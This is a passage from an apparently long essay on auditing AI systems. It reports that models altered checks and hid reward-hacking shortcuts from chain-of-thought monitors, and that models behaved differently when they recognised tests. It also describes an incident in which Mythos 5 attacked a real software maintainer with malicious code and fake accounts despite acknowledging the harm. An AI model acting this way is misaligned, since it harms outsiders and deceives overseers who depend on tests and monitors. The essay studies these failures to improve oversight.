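The error is zero if the system recognises no tests, or if recognising them does not change its behaviour. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test and changed the car's behaviour a great deal. The benchmark by Li and colleagues is relevant to q but does not measure the difference between a and b.

A clean result can also be weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose an auditor runs 300 tests and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. But if the model recognised 240 of them as tests, only the other 60 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that case is 5 per cent, assuming the 60 are typical.

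Evaluators already face this problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. Declining seems more honest than publishing a favourable result, but it leaves people who rely on the evaluator without an assessment.

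A test can also overstate the risk, because a model that thinks its targets are fictional may do things it would not do to real people. This is a common defence of bad test results, but an incident in July 2026 shows why evaluators should be wary of it.

### When training changes the sign

Training can make a sign of compliance misleading even if the model never recognises a test. Developers often reward a model for successful answers, and it may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as altering a check so that faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can look for shortcuts there. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that reading this reasoning could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

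In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 per cent is a fall in how often the model used words related to such shortcuts. Meanwhile, the features of its solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, and the model took 1,000 at the start, the figures would be:

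| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

After training, the model took a quarter more shortcuts and hid roughly four times as many. An auditor who counted only disclosed shortcuts would have reported a fall of about 10 per cent, and one who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have reported a fall of 61 per cent. Both would have concluded that training had improved the model. The two measures presumably differ because the model could still mention a shortcut but write less about it.

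In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the amount of shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, and other models may react more or less strongly. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

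An auditor should therefore ask whether training has rewarded or punished a sign before relying on it. A model's statements about being tested could become misleading in the same way. If a developer trained the model not to make them, the auditor would see fewer, but the model might recognise tests as often as before.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks by asking each to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents had access to the open internet, and that some safety filters were off so the testers could see everything the models could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the models were not told to avoid the internet.

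In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The code was not added to the project, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

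Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and UK AISI admitting that its design choices had to some degree made it possible.

The evaluation measured whether a model could solve the challenge, so the score would not have shown that the model had attacked a stranger while trying to solve it. UK AISI discovered the problem because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

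### The answers and the actions

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. It might have been mistaken, in which case better information should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the run without internet access, using software that imitated the responses of real websites.

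The researchers took the summary of earlier work that an agent uses to continue a long task, from a point just before the attack. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. From the same summary, they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

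With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs, although "continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying it out. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. They note that such an instruction would usually come from the user or operator, and that the model might have followed it more reliably from them.

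Five other models from Anthropic or OpenAI also frequently continued when their answers acknowledged the harm. The gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in the Anthropic models Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

An auditor who had questioned Mythos 5 about the rules would often have received the right answers. Questioning can show whether a model can identify a prohibited act, but the auditor also has to watch what the model does during a long and difficult task. Inquiry has the same weakness in an audit of controls.

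When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that an AI ran the project, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid reason across the models, all favouring the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured completing tasks over weighing evidence, though they had little information about how the companies trained the models. The researchers also knew the correct answer when they compiled the list, which may have made bad arguments for the wrong answer easier to spot.

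### Why the newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges, running most models several times on each. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not proceed.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
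|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

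GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 could also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

The results of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, look like a great improvement. But they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues leave the question open, which seems right given their data,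 since a model that behaved well only in tests could have produced the same scores.

The measurements have other limits. The cyber safeguards were switched off, so the rates do not describe the products customers normally use. Opus 5, one of the models under test, also ran the simulations and classified the results.

### Making tests more realistic

If a model can recognise a test, the obvious response is to make the test more realistic. The 2 per cent figure for Mythos 5 suggests that a simulation can be realistic enough for some models. But when the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the exercise, 45 per cent of its answers identified it as a test of alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replay.

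Li and colleagues built a pipeline that scores individual tests by how easily a model recognises them as tests. An auditor could use these scores to revise or discard the most obvious tests, though the next model may still recognise the ones that remain.

Realism can also be dangerous. In the July test, the models had access to the real internet, which is more realistic than any simulation, and they used it to act against real people. Anthropic writes that deliberately enabling internet access is no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber testing.

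Even a model's statement that it is in a simulation is unreliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model calls the test a simulation.

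### Sampling real use without warning

An auditor can sample real use instead of imitating it. The hospital's nurse does this when she reads 50 unflagged letters a week, since the tool sorts the letters before anyone chooses which to check. Volkswagen's software could not have adapted to such a check unless it could tell which journeys the regulator would measure.

For AI agents, an auditor would examine records of completed work that the agent had no reason to regard as a test. This removes most of the problem of agents recognising tests, but perhaps not all of it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that a model stated it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic. The model may have suspected this more often without saying so.

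In a review of its own records, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations and found three incidents, but missed a set of records containing a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, which revealed no further incidents of similar severity. The review shows that a company can search on this scale, and that a smaller search can overlook a serious case. It does not show how often such incidents happen with customers, because the records came from tests, training and other internal work.

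A reviewer or monitoring system must also recognise misconduct in the records. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable. An honest mistake and a convenient excuse can look the same in a log, so a reviewer has to check the model's stated reasons against the facts.

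Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare situations, as it was for rare types of letter. If an agent seldom gets the chance to attack an outsider, the auditor still has to create that situation in a test. Outside reviewers also need access to private records, for instance through auditors placed inside the company.

### Looking inside the model

A third possibility is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Heidari and colleagues did part of this with four of their six models. When they pushed the activity in the direction associated with tests, the models more often mentioned being tested, and the average score for such statements rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Li and colleagues cite work on other models in which strengthening or suppressing similar signals changed safety-relevant behaviour.

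An auditor could estimate the difference between a and b by running the same tests twice, once normally and once with the signal for "test" suppressed. If misconduct rose from 1 per cent to 20 per cent in the second run, the good result in the first probably depended on the model recognising the test.

The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. Strong interventions can also damage the model's overall functioning. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, one model returned empty answers at some settings. A rise in misconduct might therefore come from the damage, so the auditor should suppress a randomly chosen signal at the same strength and compare the results. If misconduct does not rise, the model may be behaving well for the right reasons, or the auditor may have suppressed the wrong signal.

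## How an audit can state and test its assumptions

An auditor can seldom remove every doubt about how a system behaves outside a test. But the auditor can write down the assumptions behind the audit's conclusion and arrange for someone to notice if one stops being true. Writing them down also lets the people who rely on the audit see its limits.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for their company-wide audits of AI developers. At each higher level, auditors get more access and take less on trust.

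| Level | Typical length and access | What auditors still take on trust | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to model internals, samples of test logs, interviews across the company | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
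| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

These estimates date from January 2026, and the last two depend on large investments starting soon. AAL-4 draws on arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

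At AAL-2, auditors could report that they had reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one product. They could still miss a model the company had trained without telling them.

The levels also differ in how far they rule out abstraction errors, where someone judges the whole from one part. One form is portfolio blindness. A company may run dozens of models, and an auditor who finds the best-known product well controlled may never see an internal research model with much wider permissions. The supplier of the letter tool might use a cautious cut-off at the hospital the auditor visited and a looser one at its other customers. In another form, a company protects its public product well but stores the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, insecurely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of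 the filters the auditor had tested.

An AAL-1 audit rules out only a few such errors. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers use. The scope covers everything the company does, apart from agreed exclusions, only at AAL-3 and above.

### Conclusions that lapse

A validity condition is a stated assumption that must be true for an audit's conclusion to hold. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the product, and to define what counts as a material change. If a condition failed, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower one until someone reviewed it. An expiry date is a simpler form of validity condition.

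A conclusion can lapse without the system having failed. If the supplier replaces release 4.2 of the letter tool with 4.3, the new release may well be better, but the auditor's evidence doesn't cover it.

Parts of a company change at different speeds, so Brundage and colleagues propose checking them on different schedules. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings and behaviour that can change overnight.

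Deciding which changes matter is hard, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this for AI. If every small update cancels the conclusion, a supplier that updates weekly will never have a valid one, but if only major updates count, many small ones can add up to a different system. Rerunning the original test after each update is an inexpensive partial answer. Running only 300 of the letters would expose a badly broken release, but by the rule of three a clean result would show only that the miss rate was below about 1 in 100. Rerunning all 3,000 is better if the supplier has not trained the tool on them. Auditors can guard against this by keeping the letters secret and planting canary data, distinctive text that would later reveal whether a model had learned from the test set.

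### An assurance case for the letter tool

An assurance case is a written argument that a system meets a requirement. It contains a claim, the evidence, the reasoning that connects them, and the defeaters. Defeaters are reasons that would defeat the claim. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Writing out the argument lets a sceptical reader challenge a particular step.

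A short case for the letter tool might begin like this:

- Claim: for the next 12 months, release 4.2 will miss at most 1 in 1,000 of the urgent, typed referral letters about adults that the hospital group receives.
- Evidence: the tool missed none of 3,000 such letters, which the auditor drew at random from the past year's post.
- Argument: a tool with a higher miss rate would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time, and the tool, the letters and the way staff use the flags will stay much as they were.
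- Defeaters: the doctors who labelled the letters may have overlooked some urgent ones, or the supplier may have trained the tool on the test letters.

The second half of the argument is the part most likely to fail, so the case needs an assumption for each kind of limit.

| Limit | Assumption | Signal that it has failed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Staff use the tool only to flag letters, never to rank patients | Access logs show the booking team opening the urgency scores | The hospital stops that use until an auditor has tested it |
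| Inputs and population | Fewer than 2 per cent of urgent letters are longer than three pages | A monthly count reaches 1 per cent | A nurse reads every long letter, and the auditor tests a new sample |
| Measure and threshold | A flag appears within an hour, so a caught letter is also an early one | Time stamps show a longer delay for more than 1 letter in 100 | Staff read letters as they arrive until the delay clears |
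| Part of the system examined | Every flag in the tool's log also reaches the staff inbox | The daily totals for the log and the inbox differ | The IT team resends the missing flags the same day |
| Version and period | Neither the tool nor the language model beneath it has changed, and the audit is under 12 months old | The supplier announces a change, 20 stored letters get different scores in a nightly rerun, or the date passes | The conclusion lapses, and staff read all letters until the auditor has repeated the test |

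The 2 per cent is the share of long letters at which the tool's overall miss rate reaches 1 in 1,000, if it misses 1 in 20 long letters and no others. Setting the alarm at 1 per cent gives the hospital time to act. The nightly rerun would catch an unannounced change to the underlying model.

The actions have to work quickly. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers correcting a system in use rarely have time to retrain it. Most of the actions in the table therefore rely on people reading letters, which is slow but can start the same day.

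The auditor also has to deal with the defeaters. If the supplier never had access to the test letters, the auditor can rule it out as a source of trouble. The doctors' labels are harder to rule out. Suppose two other doctors reread 200 of the letters labelled non-urgent and find no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 1.5 per cent of such letters could still be urgent. About 1,800 of them arrive each week, so there could be up to 27 unrecognised urgent letters a week, in addition to the 200 recognised ones. If the tool missed all 27, its true miss rate would be about 12 per cent. The case should therefore list this defeater as open until someone has reread many more letters.

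### Looking beyond the specification

Every row in the table covers a problem that someone has already thought of. To find others, auditors need some freedom. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should choose their own measures and methods, and be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Otherwise a company can formally meet its commitments while the serious risks go unexamined.

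In exploratory testing, a person tries to make the system fail without following a fixed list. A tester with two days and the letter tool might discover that it overlooks letters about two patients, or letters in which the only urgent detail is in a pasted laboratory result. The auditor can't estimate how common these failures are from ten such cases, because the tester went looking for them. The auditor has to draw a fresh sample of letters about two patients and measure the miss rate in that sample. Brundage and colleagues also recommend registering the questions and criteria for success before the main test, so that readers can tell a planned result from a discovery.

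Incident reports come from people who were not looking for a fault. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that no single group sees every failure. A company's own engineers know the system best, but users meet failures that controlled tests never produce. They also note that it is hard to decide which reports to count. A doctor might complain that the tool missed a handwritten letter, and an auditor checking compliance could discard the complaint as outside the intended use. The hospital should still keep it, because a growing number of such complaints is a sign that staff are using the tool for something new.

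Monitoring in use can catch failures without a theory of their cause. The nurse already does this for letters the tool could read, by checking 50 unflagged letters a week, or about 1 in 36. A tool exactly at the limit misses about 10 urgent letters a year, and she would find two or more of them in only about 3 per cent of years. If the tool missed ten times as many, she would find at least two in about 78 per cent of years. The hospital could therefore treat two finds within 12 months as a reason to suspend the audit's conclusion, whatever the cause.

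The hospital should test that signal too. It could slip 20 invented urgent letters into the nurse's samples over a year without telling her which they were. If she missed 5 of them, she would probably be missing about a quarter of the real urgent letters.

A change may call for a new audit of the documents as well as the system. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the public version and promised a further review if the revision contained anything that materially affected METR's opinion.

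### METR staff inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, and many depend on the procedures around it. Evaluation awareness makes late testing even less informative.

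Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the information and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

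METR had already started studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, including about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

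METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion, and outsiders cannot check.

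The arrangement produced a public disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who saw only the conclusion about risk would not know that one of the criteria was in doubt.

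### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary between the four organisations involved. Most of the details below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
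|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that existing tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is planned |
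| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |

Apollo Research's work comes close to testing an assurance case. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model could hide its reasoning, a record of no attempts would be weak evidence that it had never tried. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

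OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but interviews are one of the best ways to learn that staff do not follow a written procedure. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

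Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than management will see them. Transluce takes no payment, but it hopes for broader access in early 2027, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

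NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the promise unfulfilled, and thinks that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. His description of Goodfire's role seems fair, since the project's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

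METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI resemble AAL-2 in access and length, though each covers only part of the company. AAL-3 would require assessors to have the authority to examine anything they choose, which neither arrangement gives them.

### The UK roadmap

Most suppliers of ordinary AI tools will never have evaluators in their offices. They will rely on commercial auditors, and the British government has tried to develop that market. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of this market. The department thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI.

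The government planned to bring auditors and other experts together to work on professional standards, skills and access to information, and to set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These steps could make auditors more competent and give them better evidence, but they do not require companies to give auditors access to their systems. The government's website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the previous administration, so it may not reflect current policy.

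### Objections to wider audits

Wider audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A small supplier could not pay that, but the case for the letter tool needs mostly counts and time stamps that a hospital's computers can already record, plus a few days of exploratory testing. The expensive levels make sense for companies whose failures could harm very many people.

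Open-ended work is also hard to compare. If one auditor finds four faults in a tool and another finds nine in a rival product, the second auditor may just have been better at looking. Speaking about Anthropic's evaluators, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Auditors can run the same fixed test on every product and report their exploratory findings separately, with the hours they spent. Buyers can then compare the fixed test results, but they should not rank suppliers by the exploratory findings, which remain impossible to compare.

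Liability may stop auditors from saying anything useful. An auditor is usually much smaller than the company it examines, and could face a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an outside opinion would help most. They propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, and suggest that companies promise in their contracts not to retaliate. Stating validity conditions should also help, because an auditor who has named a condition is less open to legal claims if it fails. These measures are promising, but if the protection is too broad, an injured person may be unable to get compensation from either the developer or the auditor. Accepted practice for AI audits is also still too unsettled for a court to apply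 easily.

Companies have good and bad reasons to limit access. A leaked training method could help a competitor, and stolen weights could help a criminal, but a company may also want to hide a failure. Auditors can work on the company's premises, divide the most sensitive material between them, and send an unredacted report to the board or a regulator. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. These measures address the good reasons fairly well, but nothing adequately addresses the bad ones while access is voluntary, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline the audit or choose another auditor.

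Monitoring detects only what someone has built it to record. Separate sources of information reduce the risk of a shared blind spot, as UK AISI's network monitoring did in the July incident. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers, and also keeping records of all the computing power a company uses, which could expose an unreported training run. But all of these measures will miss a harm that leaves no trace in any log and that no employee or user recognises as harm. Auditors can make such cases rarer, but they have no method for determining how many remain.

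Finally, people may not read a long list of conditions, so it helps a little to put the important limits first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the use of AI agents inside four companies, begins with the exact assessment window and a statement that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker that would show each company's current audit conclusions and change when they lapse. A hospital manager could then check one status instead of reading twelve pages. If a computer can check a condition, the supplier can build the check into the product, as car makers do. The letter tool could then send everything to a nurse when its version changes. A patient who hears that the hospital uses an audited tool will not look up the other conditions, and has to rely on the staff to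 act when a signal appears.
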